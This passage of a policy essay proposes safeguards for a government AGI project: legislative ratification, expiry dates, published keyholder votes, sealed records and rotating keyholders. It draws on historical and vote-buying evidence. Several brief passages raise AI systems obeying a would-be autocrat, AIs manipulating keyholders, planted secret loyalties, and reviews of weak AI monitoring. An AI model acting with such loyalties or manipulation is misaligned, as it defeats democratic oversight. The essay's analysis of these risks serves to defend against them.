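A vote on AGI would often depend on classified facts, such as how close a rival is to catching up or what a model did in testing. Marsh points out in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that members can hardly discuss these facts in open session, and that few of them understand the subject. Legislatures can meet in secret, though they rarely do. The House held a closed session on surveillance in March 2008, its first in 25 years. A more practical arrangement would be a public text stating what Congress is authorising, with a secret annex that every member may read in a secure room.

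Legislators might not read the evidence for a decision before voting on whether to ratify it. Before the Senate voted in 2002 to authorise the invasion of Iraq, its members could read a 92-page intelligence assessment of Iraq's weapons. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary.

Presidents can also limit who hears a secret. For the most sensitive covert operations, American law lets them brief only eight legislators: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of the government's warrantless surveillance programme in a small briefing of this kind in 2003. He then wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand, saying that without staff or lawyers to consult he could not "fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme, and kept a sealed copy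 of the letter. Eight legislators who may not consult anyone add very little to nine keyholders, because they are another small group that holds the secret.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the most worrying precedent. It cost about $2 billion, and the War Department hid the money under vague headings in the army's budget. In February 1944, three House leaders learned what the money was for, and a few senators learned that June. Nearly everyone else in Congress voted for it without knowing its purpose. Senator Harry Truman came close to finding out while leading a committee that investigated waste in war spending, but in June 1943 the Secretary of War asked him to leave certain plants alone, and he agreed. He learned the full story only after becoming president in April 1945.

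A legislature can fund an AGI project for years without ever deciding to have one. A ratification rule would therefore need to forbid payments to any project that Congress had not expressly approved.

Marsh's remedy for ignorance is a Joint Select Committee on AGI, with members from both chambers, specialist staff and the power to demand confidential information from AI companies. It would last two years and could investigate but not authorise. The idea is sound, but the history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy suggests a risk. From 1946 to 1977, that committee's eighteen members of Congress had a legal right to full information about the nuclear programme. They became experts, but also some of nuclear power's most loyal promoters. A committee like this should prepare the other members to vote but should not make the decision for them.

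Legislators would also need sources of information that the project's leaders do not control. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year and that these reports must become public within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security. A special inspector general for the AGI project could do the same with more expertise.

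### Expiry dates

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible, with no end date. Presidents relied on the authorisation for more than twenty years, including against groups that did not exist in 2001. An open-ended approval for AGI would go out of date much faster.

If a power has an expiry date, the legislature can refuse to continue it by doing nothing. This can happen even after renewal has come to look like a formality. Congress set an end date for several of the surveillance powers it passed in 2001 and renewed them many times, but they lapsed in March 2020 when the two chambers failed to agree on another renewal.

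Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* observes that Congress must pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, which makes these bills an easy way to get AI rules into law. The yearly renewal of an AGI project should have a separate vote, however, because if it were included in one of these bills, a member who wanted to refuse it would also have to vote against soldiers' pay.

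### Whether legislatures are too slow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares AI companies to the hobbits of *The Lord of the Rings* and governments to Treebeard, a slow-moving tree who takes a whole day to say hello. The comparison is fair for an ordinary year in Congress, but less fair for a crisis, when Congress can move faster.

On 8 December 1941, President Roosevelt asked Congress at about 12.30 p.m. to declare war on Japan. Both chambers voted within about an hour, and Roosevelt signed the declaration at 4.10 p.m., about 27 hours after the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor.

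The bank rescue of 2008 was harder to pass because many members of Congress hated it. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion on 20 September. The House rejected an expanded version on 29 September, and the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 777 points that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October, and the House passed it on 3 October, 13 days after the Treasury's request.

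The law improved a lot in those days. The Treasury's draft would have barred the courts from reviewing its decisions. The final version removed that clause, created a special inspector general and held back a second payment of $350 billion until the president asked for it. But Congress chose the wrong default for that payment, which would go ahead unless both chambers objected. When the request came in January 2009, the Senate voted 52 to 42 not to object. A week later the House voted 270 to 155 to object, but the payment still went ahead because the Senate had not objected.

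South Korea's case was the fastest and the closest to a coup. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Under the constitution, he had to lift it if a majority of all 300 members of the National Assembly demanded it. Police blocked the gates, and some members climbed the fence to get in. Soldiers forced their way in through windows while staff piled furniture against the doors. Shortly after 1 a.m. the members present voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4.30.

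South Korea's legislature used a power to object, a kind of power that did badly in the American cases. It worked in South Korea because a single chamber could use it by simple majority and the president had no veto. In the United States in 2019, both chambers voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

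Yet the vote in Seoul did not physically stop the soldiers. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag members out of the chamber, but they had not done so. Forethought thinks that officers who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe, and warns that AI systems loyal to one person might not refuse. This is the most serious limit on what the South Korean case can prove. A legislature facing an obedient AI army would need some physical control over it, such as a share of the decryption key.

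These are also cases that people remember because the legislature acted. In all of them the emergency was plain, which may not be true of a training run. A legislature can vote within hours, but in that time it can rarely do more than take the executive's word for the facts. In August 1964 Congress took three days to authorise force in Vietnam, with only two senators voting against, after reports of a second attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. That attack almost certainly never happened.

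### Party loyalty

A ratification vote is weakest when the leader's party controls the legislature and obeys the leader. In South Korea, 172 of the opposition's 192 members voted to end martial law, but only 18 of the ruling party's 108 did. If the ruling party had held 180 of the 300 seats and each side had voted at the same rate, there would have been about 137 votes to end martial law, fewer than the 151 required.

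The problem is worse in parliamentary systems, where the government normally has a majority in the legislature. Seven of the nine founding countries Forethought proposes have parliamentary systems. Germany requires its parliament, the Bundestag, to approve military deployments abroad. In November 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder doubted that his coalition would support sending troops to join the American campaign after 11 September, so he combined the decision with a vote of confidence. Coalition members who opposed the deployment could then stop it only by bringing down their own government. Schröder won with two votes more than he needed.

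Legislators sometimes rebel against their own party. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria, with 30 Conservatives voting against their prime minister, David Cameron. Cameron had held the vote and then respected the result, though no law obliged him to do either.

Ratification protects best when the opposition controls at least one chamber, and much less when one party controls the whole government. A would-be autocrat can wait for one-party control, so irreversible decisions should require a high vote threshold, even if that causes some obstruction.

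### What current proposals would give Congress

The main American proposals, as their sponsors and commentators describe them, give officials, judges and private auditors the power to make decisions about particular models, and none gives Congress a vote on those decisions.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to a newsletter summary, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), government or licensed private testers could block both releases and internal training. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental.

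That longer wait is the best opportunity for ratification in any current proposal, though Amodei does not present it as one. Sixty to 90 days is about what the War Powers Resolution allows, and at least twice as long as any arms-sale review. Congress could hold a guaranteed vote in that time without adding any delay. Fourteen days would be tight, since Congress took 13 to pass the bank rescue while the financial system was collapsing. The trigger would also need a clearer definition, because "significantly more capable" is open to the kind of dispute that arose over Libya, when the Obama administration argued that its military campaign did not count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution.

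The bill that Anthropic drafted takes nearly the opposite approach. Politico revealed in October that the company had been pitching it to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question afresh and weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer.

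The draft would require two keys to stop a model but none to release it, which is backwards for anything irreversible. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for safe models under the draft, so only a new Act of Congress could tighten the rules. Congress already has the power to pass such an Act, and the president could veto it. After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the clause overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

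The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. As *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measurable threshold that officials could adjust, and an under secretary of commerce would write the rules and license the auditors whom the largest developers must hire. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. So one official could stop a model quickly, but a developer could proceed unless someone objected.

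All these proposals regulate private companies. Their checks would be much weaker in a state-run AGI project, because the Commerce Secretary and the head of the project would both work for the president. An independent court would still provide some check, and a legislature would provide a stronger one because it also controls the money.

Forethought's proposals come closest to legislative oversight. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, and software would flag suspicious behaviour to bodies such as congressional committees. National security whistleblowers could speak to Congress, and its auditors, the Government Accountability Office, would get more capacity to examine military and intelligence systems. Forethought also wants someone to prepare a template for a government-led AI project, with a governing board, outside audits and clauses that make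 powers expire. Legislators would learn what was happening, which Truman's committee never managed to do, but nobody would have to wait for their consent.

Forethought also mentions an executive order that gives parts of the American government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This arrangement does not help Congress, but a ratification law could give the committee preparing the vote the same access on the same day, so that its staff could test the model themselves.

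Such a law would be difficult to pass because it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September 2026 Congress was still far from agreeing on any AI rules and President Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Congress did take back a power over a president's veto with the War Powers Resolution, but that was after years of war in Vietnam, when Watergate had badly weakened Nixon. An approval rule for AGI would be far easier to enact before a project exists and a president gets used to running it without one.

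## Publishing how keyholders voted

A legislature could ratify only a few of an AGI project's decisions. The keyholders would make the rest alone, and outsiders can't tell an honest keyholder from a captured one without knowing how each voted. Publishing votes delays decisions much less than ratification does, because nobody has to wait for several hundred legislators. But it also lets a briber check whether a keyholder voted as agreed, which under some conditions makes five keyholders cheaper to bribe than one.

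None of the three AGI arrangements includes this check, so the evidence comes from economic theory, central banks and outside reviews of an AI company.

### What to publish, and when

A project could publish anything from the bare fact of a vote to everything the keyholders read beforehand.

| Published item | How outsiders could use it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| That a vote took place | Notice when a required vote never happened | That the project has reached a new stage |
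| The tally | See how close the decision was | Whether the votes a briber paid for turned up |
| Names | Hold individuals responsible and look for blocs | Which keyholders to reward or punish |
| Reasons | Compare them with the law and the facts | Some technical detail |
| Dissents | Learn which objections the majority rejected | Weak points that a thief or rival could exploit |
| Evidence | Judge whether the decision was right | Secrets about the system and its defences |

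Each item can be released immediately, after a delay, or only to an oversight body whose members have security clearance. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, combines the first two. On the day of a decision, its interest-rate committee names who voted for and against. It releases minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years.

### How publicity could restrain a captured keyholder

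Publishing votes influences keyholders who have something to lose, such as an elected seat, their reputation or, under a recall rule, the post itself. Journalists can use the record to ask why a keyholder who warned about a model in March approved it in April. Courts need written reasons as well as names, because without them a judge can hardly check whether the keyholders considered what the law required.

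All of this takes time, so for irreversible decisions the names and reasons have to be published before the decision takes effect. The law could require, say, 30 days between publishing a vote to release a model's weights and releasing them. For emergency stops, publishing the votes afterwards is enough.

Published votes might also expose keyholders who always vote together. Suppose two honest keyholders each approve 80 per cent of requests and decide independently. They will agree on 68 per cent of votes (0.8² + 0.2²), and the chance that they agree 20 times in a row is about 1 in 2,200. Nine keyholders make 36 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair agrees 20 times in a row by chance is about 1 in 60. A perfect match over 20 votes would therefore be worth investigating.

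After only four votes, though, any given pair has about a 1 in 5 chance of voting identically, and a project may hold only four irreversible votes in total. Honest keyholders also read the same evidence, so they will agree more often than this calculation assumes. A group that changes its mind whenever the leader does is a better sign of capture.

### How to buy a committee for almost nothing

The best argument against open votes comes from *Bribing Voters* (2007), by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó. The paper shows that an outsider can control a committee at no cost if they can reward decisive votes differently from others. The 2004 draft begins with a property developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours for far too little. The same method would work on five keyholders with a threshold of three.

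Suppose a proposal would do each keyholder harm worth c if it passed. A vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome, given how the others voted. The briber promises each keyholder a tiny sum e for voting yes, plus c if that yes vote turns out to be pivotal. Each keyholder then faces these payoffs:

| How many of the other four vote yes | Payoff for voting no | Payoff for voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one (the proposal fails either way) | 0 | e |
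| Two (this vote is pivotal) | 0 | −c + c + e = e |
| Three or four (the proposal passes either way) | −c | −c + e |

Voting yes pays each keyholder e more in every row, so all five accept the bribe and vote yes. The proposal would still pass 4–1 if any one of them voted no, so nobody is pivotal and the briber never pays c. If c is $100 million and e is $1,000, the keyholders lose $500 million in total and receive $5,000, whereas a single keyholder deciding alone would have demanded $100 million.

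The keyholders may expect this and promise each other to vote no, but each still gains by breaking the promise. They would need an enforceable contract, such as one that imposes a heavy fine on anyone who votes yes.

The briber needs only one more vote than the threshold to ensure that nobody is pivotal. That means four of the five keyholders, or seven under a 6-of-9 rule.

Real bribery is harder than this. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps promises, which is reasonable for a company that lobbies the same legislature for decades, but less so for someone who means to seize power once and won't need a good reputation afterwards. The briber also has to approach at least four people, any of whom might go to the police. If each of four people has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one will. Many people would also refuse to betray their country for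 $1,000, even if they were sure their vote made no difference.

But governments can make such offers openly and legally. Under Forethought's decryption rule, the United States would need five partners to unlock the weights. It could offer each of six partners a small trade concession for agreeing, and a very large one to any partner whose consent was decisive. If all six agreed, no partner's consent would be decisive, so the United States would owe only the small concessions.

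Bribes can also be cheap without any special promise to pivotal voters. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* considers three members, each of whom would privately lose some amount between 0 and 1 if the proposal passed. The briber offers all three the same flat payment for a yes vote. However small the payment, there is an equilibrium in which all three accept, because none expects to be pivotal. A payment just above 8/27 each rules out every other equilibrium. The total is about 8/9, which is less than the worst-affected member alone might lose.

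It is hard to know how often any of this happens. Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. Pivotal bribes are one of many possible explanations.

### What raises the price

The cost of a bribe depends heavily on the voting rule and on what outsiders can see. In the table, there are five keyholders, the threshold is three except where stated, and each keyholder loses $100 million if the proposal passes. The last two rows extend Dal Bó's three-member calculation to five members.

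| Arrangement | Cheapest reliable bribe |
|---|---|
| Open votes; keyholders care only about the result | Almost nothing |
| Open votes; two of the five refuse all bribes | $300 million |
| Open votes; all five must agree | $500 million |
| Secret ballot; only the result is public | $300 million |
| Open votes; voting yes costs $20 million in reputation | $80 million |
| Open votes; voting yes costs $80 million in reputation | $320 million |

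Unanimity defeats the trick because every keyholder is pivotal once the others have agreed, so the briber must pay all five in full. Honest keyholders have a similar effect. If two of the five refuse bribes, the briber needs all three of the others, so each of them is pivotal. In general, n − k honest keyholders are enough to restore the full price, one fewer than it takes to block the proposal.

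Under a secret ballot, the briber can't tell who voted yes, let alone who was pivotal. The only workable offer is to pay certain keyholders if the proposal passes. Three of them must want it to pass, so the bribe costs three times c.

An advantage of open votes is that a keyholder who votes yes takes the blame, so the briber has to compensate at least four people for their lost reputations. If a secret ballot would shield everyone from blame, open votes protect better once the blame is worth more than three-quarters of c, or $75 million here. In a dispute over how large a training run should be, the blame might well be worth more than that. For a decision that would help someone end democratic government, c is enormous and the blame may be worth nothing, because a successful dictator can protect accomplices from the press.

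The case for publishing votes also depends on who would blame the keyholders. Dal Bó recommends open votes only where pressure on individual members is "strong and well advised". He uses this to explain why the European Central Bank, whose board members come from different countries, keeps individual votes secret while the Bank of England publishes them. Forethought's nine founders are closer to the European case, because a government that refused to unlock a model might be right and its own voters might still punish it for giving up a national advantage.

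A secret ballot among nine keyholders is difficult to keep secret. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* shows that brokers can enforce bribes without seeing any individual vote, as long as they can see the results of small groups and withhold future payments when the count falls short. A tally of 9–0 reveals every vote, and a briber who paid for seven votes and sees six knows that at least one bribed keyholder didn't vote as agreed. A secret ballot should therefore report only whether the proposal passed.

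Cryptographic keys can also reveal how keyholders voted. In Shamir's scheme, each share is a point at a known position on a curve, so whoever combines the shares can see which keyholders supplied them. If the project's leader controls the machine that combines them, the leader knows how everyone voted but the public doesn't. Dal Bó notes that if a briber has a spy at a secret ballot, it is better to make the votes public. A leader might learn the votes even without a spy, by having AIs read the keyholders' messages.

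### Threats

Dal Bó considers only payments, but the same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose a leader threatens each of the five keyholders with a punishment worse than c for a no vote that defeats the proposal, and a small punishment for any other no vote. All five vote yes, and the leader never has to punish anyone.

Requiring unanimity makes bribery expensive because the briber must pay all five keyholders for complying. It does not help against a leader who makes threats, because that leader pays nothing when everyone obeys.

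A secret ballot helps more, because the leader can't tell whom to punish. The leader could still threaten to punish all five keyholders if the proposal fails. That threat is plausible from a president whose own appointees hold the keys, but much less so from one of nine governments, which would have to retaliate against several allies, including some that had voted as it wished.

For irreversible decisions, a proposal could be required to pass both a public vote and a secret one. A frightened keyholder could then vote yes in public and no in secret. The public would know who had supported the proposal, and a briber would again have to pay at least three keyholders in full. But keyholders could also obstruct in secret, perhaps because a rival government had paid them to. The arrangement would protect citizens chosen by lot in the same way. Nobody has tested it on AGI keyholders.

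Dal Bó suggests a different use for secrecy, in which members vote secretly on whether to require unanimity before they vote openly on the proposal. If any two of the five keyholders could demand unanimity, the cheapest bribe would rise from almost nothing to $400 million. If all five had to demand it, the cheapest bribe would be $100 million, because the briber could prevent the change by buying a single keyholder. The two-person threshold gives more protection, but it also lets two keyholders block a proposal when it would otherwise take three.

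### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its debates

The best evidence on how openness changes a powerful committee comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and had kept transcripts, though most members believed that no full record survived. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the transcripts existed, and the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Economists can therefore compare how members spoke when they expected privacy with how they spoke once they knew the transcripts would be published.

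Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would turn the meetings into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested a version of this claim. They reasoned that members who care about their careers will hesitate to disagree in public, and used the transcripts to record when members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. Members voiced disagreement less often after 1993.

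The committee's formal votes had never shown much disagreement. Meade calculated that between 1989 and 1997 members disagreed with the proposed interest rate about 30 per cent of the time in discussion, but dissented in only about 7.5 per cent of formal votes. The votes therefore left out about three-quarters of the disagreement. An AGI board that approved a training run 9–0 might likewise include several members who had argued against it in discussion.

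Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, found a more favourable result. They used software to sort members' remarks in the transcripts of Greenspan's 149 meetings as chairman into 40 topics. They then compared newer members with experienced ones before and after 1993, on the theory that newcomers have more need to build a reputation. After 1993, newcomers came better prepared, raising more topics and citing more figures when the committee discussed the economy. But when it debated interest rates, they took less part and kept closer to Greenspan's subjects.

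To weigh the gain from preparation against the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members later took up the topics each speaker had raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure after 1993, which suggests that the gain was larger. But influence is not the same as good judgement, and the study covers only one committee under an unusually dominant chairman.

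Neither study tests named votes, because the Federal Reserve was already publishing those before 1993, and neither tests bribery or threats. Disagreement may also have dropped less than it appears, since members who dislike being on the record can hold the real debate before the meeting starts.

Publishing named votes need not suppress dissent. The Bank of England's nine-member committee publishes how each member voted, yet in August 2005 the Bank's governor, Mervyn King, opposed a cut in interest rates and lost 5–4. Alan Greenspan never lost a vote in more than eighteen years as chairman of the Federal Reserve, although his committee also named its dissenters. The difference probably arises because British law makes each member of the Bank's committee answer for his or her own vote, while the Federal Reserve has long valued consensus.

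The Bank of England's record also shows how visible a pivotal vote can be. In August 2025, four members wanted to hold interest rates, four wanted a quarter-point cut, and Alan Taylor wanted a half-point cut. In a second vote, Taylor backed the smaller cut, and it passed 5–4. The published minutes show whose switch decided the result, and a pivotal bribe depends on that information.

For ordinary AGI decisions, a reasonable rule would be to publish each keyholder's vote by name, with short written reasons, at once and keep the debate private for longer. But a captured board could do irreparable harm if the debate were kept from everyone for five years, so a security-cleared committee of the legislature could read the full transcript within days.

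### What a redacted account can hide

An AGI project would have good reasons to withhold some of what its keyholders saw. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, leaves out specific weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AIs, partly to keep the details out of future models' training data. But when the public sees only part of the evidence, it may reach the wrong conclusion even if every published sentence is true.

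METR's reviewers could compare the two versions of that report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

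Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, and did neither. So a reviewer can sometimes publish a conclusion without revealing the secret evidence that supports it. The review was light and based only on the internal report, and METR expected to do later reviews on different terms.

In the second example, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk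 of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary of the central estimate, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to the threshold. If keyholders had to vote again whenever a project crossed such a threshold, a summary like this could persuade the public that no vote was due.

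METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research speed suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. According to Brinsa, METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. That is a serious objection to relying on cleared reviewers, but for weapons or stolen-weights risks there may be no better option.

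In both reviews, the company being reviewed controlled the redactions. A government project would have the same conflict of interest and stronger legal powers to keep secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the US Air Force withhold its report on a fatal bomber crash from the victims' widows. The Court did not read the report before ruling. The report, which became public about half a century later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. Keyholders should therefore have no say in what the public may read about their own votes. A judge or inspector general who has read the full record should decide.

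### Sealed records

Officials who are allowed to publish a record years later may be tempted to rewrite it first. A hash function, a standard cryptographic tool, can reveal whether they have. It turns any document into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to forge a second document with the same hash. The project would publish the hash on the day of the vote and the document later, so that anyone could recompute the hash and check whether it matched.

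The document must also contain a long random number. Nine yes-or-no votes can come out in only 512 ways, so without the random number an outsider could compute all 512 hashes and find the one that matched.

The same method works for partial redaction. If the project hashes each paragraph separately, it can publish the harmless paragraphs immediately and replace each withheld one with its hash. When the rest is published, readers can check that it is the text officials originally withheld. Each new record can also include the hash of the one before, so that nobody can remove a vote from the middle of the series unnoticed.

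Even if the record is hashed, officials could destroy it or extend the delay indefinitely. To prevent this, the project could encrypt the record and use Shamir's method to divide the key among, say, the legislature, a court and the inspector general, so that any two of them could decrypt the record without the project's consent.

If keyholders get a receipt proving how they voted, they can show later that someone altered their vote, but they can also show the receipt to a briber. They could safely have receipts for an open vote, where the briber already knows how they voted, but not for a secret ballot.

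A hash also cannot show that a document was true when the keyholders sealed it. If they wrote down false reasons, the public will eventually read them. An inspector who attended the meeting and sealed a separate account the same day could catch this.

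## Limiting terms and rotating keyholders

A term limit removes a keyholder on a date set in advance, without anyone having to prove wrongdoing. Published votes may show that a keyholder always sides with the president, but they do not remove that keyholder. A term limit also gives a briber less time to build a relationship with a keyholder. But every departure creates a vacancy, and a leader who chooses enough of the replacements controls the keys.

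No AGI plan limits its keyholders' terms, so the evidence comes from central banks, bribery experiments, Brazilian mayors and the volunteers who help guard one of the internet's most important keys.

### Four ways to limit service

| Design | Route of capture it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total service, with reappointment allowed until then | Long-running bribery and collusion | Keyholders still want to please whoever reappoints them |
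| One fixed term, with no reappointment | Pressure through the promise of another term | Every keyholder will need another job |
| Staggered terms | Filling the board with loyalists all at once | A leader who stays long enough fills the seats anyway |
| Rotation among a larger pool | Bribes and deals arranged before a decision | Whoever controls the rota can choose the voters |

A project can combine these designs, for example by giving keyholders single terms that end in different years. None of them hinders someone who bypasses the keys by stealing the weights or planting a secret loyalty in the AIs.

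Rotation among a pool works best if nobody can predict who will vote. Suppose a leader controls seven members of a pool of 21, and each decision goes to a panel of seven drawn at random. The chance that the leader controls at least four of the panel is about 1 in 8, and at least five about 1 in 58. But if approval requires five votes and the leader can resubmit a failed proposal to a new panel each time, the leader will probably succeed within forty attempts. The leader should therefore have to wait several months before resubmitting a rejected proposal.

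If all 21 members hold cryptographic key shares and any five shares unlock the weights, five of the leader's seven members can unlock them no matter who is drawn for the panel. Only the current panel should have working shares, so the project would have to replace the shares for each new panel.

Rotation might also protect people from manipulation by the AI. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the rotating staff member who carries out pauses kept away from the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. A keyholder who took an AI's advice for years would face a similar danger.

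### How many seats one leader can fill

If one leader fills every vacancy on a staggered board, the number of appointments is roughly

years in power × number of seats ÷ length of a term

For seven keyholders, this gives:

| Length of term | Vacancies | Seats filled in 4 years | Seats filled in 8 years | Time to fill four | Time to fill five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | One a year | 4 | 7 | 4 years | 5 years |
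| 14 years | One every two years | 2 | 4 | 8 years | 10 years |

If keyholders serve seven-year terms, a leader can appoint enough of them to meet a threshold of four in one four-year term of office, and a threshold of five a year later. If they serve 14-year terms, a president limited to eight years in office can reach four but not five. If the first vacancy falls in the president's first week, the fourth comes after six years rather than eight, so the law should place vacancies late in the presidential term.

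Hastings-Woodhouse offers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model for appointing an AGI board. The commission's five members serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. On an AGI board with the same rules, a president would fill four of the five seats in four years, enough for a two-thirds vote. The party limit would help a little, but the fourth appointee could be a loyal independent.

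Early resignations can give one president more appointments than staggered terms are meant to allow. The Federal Reserve's seven governors have 14-year terms, but few serve them in full. By February 2014, five years after becoming president, Barack Obama had appointed every governor then in office, although the schedule alone would have given him three seats. A replacement for a governor who leaves early serves only the rest of the term, but the president still chooses the replacement.

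A better remedy is to appoint a deputy along with each keyholder. If the keyholder resigns, the deputy takes over, so the current leader gains nothing by persuading keyholders to resign. The threshold should also be a fixed number of votes. If it were two-thirds of the keyholders in office, a leader who left three of the seven seats empty would need only three votes instead of five.

Splitting the appointments among several bodies gives more protection than lengthening the terms. Suppose the president fills three of the seven seats, the legislature two and the courts two. No president could then have appointed more than three of the sitting keyholders, however long the presidency lasted. The protection is weaker if the president's party also controls the legislature. With seven-year terms and evenly spaced vacancies, the president and legislature together could fill three seats in four years,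 four in five and five in six. They would reach each total only a year later than a president who fills every seat.

In South Korea, the president, the National Assembly and the chief justice each choose three of the Constitutional Court's nine judges, and removing a president takes six votes. When the Assembly impeached President Yoon in December 2024, the three seats it fills were vacant, so all six remaining judges would have had to agree to remove him. The president formally appoints all nine judges, and the acting president refused to appoint the Assembly's choices. The next acting president filled two of the seats, and in April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon. An AGI law could prevent such a delay by giving a chosen candidate the seat automatically after 30 days.

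The nine founding governments in Forethought's proposal already change at different times because each country holds its own elections. But the draft treaty is interim, so the whole arrangement would be renegotiated at once, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might have far more power over its partners than it had when they signed. Interim arrangements can also last a long time. Intelsat, the satellite organisation Forethought took as its model, operated under them from 1964 to 1973.

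### Evidence that rotation reduces bribery

The best-known evidence is a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn, published in a journal in 2004. The working paper, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), describes how students played firms and officials for 30 rounds, under instructions that never mentioned bribery. In each round, the firm could offer the official up to nine "talers", an invented currency, and the experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest option and a harmful one, which gave the firm 20 talers more, cost the official 6 and took 3 from each of 16 other players. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

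Abbink randomly paired firms with officials in each round and compared the results with those of fixed pairs from an earlier experiment. The average offer was 43.7 per cent lower with random partners (1.65 talers) than with fixed ones (2.93 talers). Officials chose the harmful option in 14.3 per cent of rounds with random partners, compared with 43.3 per cent with fixed ones.

Later experiments mostly had similar results, though rotation seems to affect officials more reliably than bribers. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) found that rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but that officials accepted fewer. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) reported a bribery experiment in both countries, in which officials who dealt with strangers were more likely to take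 the money and do nothing in return.

These results probably overstate how much rotation would reduce bribery of AGI keyholders. A firm that bribes a customs officer wants favours every week, so it needs a lasting relationship. Someone who bribes an AGI keyholder may need only one vote. Abbink points out that people have bribed Olympic officials over the choice of a host city, although each choice happens only once. The players in Abbink's experiment also couldn't identify each other, whereas a briber can look up a keyholder's name.

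There is little evidence on staff rotation from real workplaces. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, collects the available evidence from customs services. In 2002, Moldova moved 80 per cent of the staff at one customs office, which then reportedly collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. But in Serbia during the 1990s, corrupt networks quickly adapted to new border crossings. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs service sold the secret rotation schedule to criminal groups.

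Leaders can also misuse rotation. U4 cites a warning that corrupt superiors may use it to punish subordinates who resist them, and most of the Turkish police officers in one study thought their superiors applied it unfairly. A leader who could choose when keyholders rotate could remove an honest one just before a vote. The law should therefore fix the rotation dates or leave them to a public draw.

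### Last terms and later jobs

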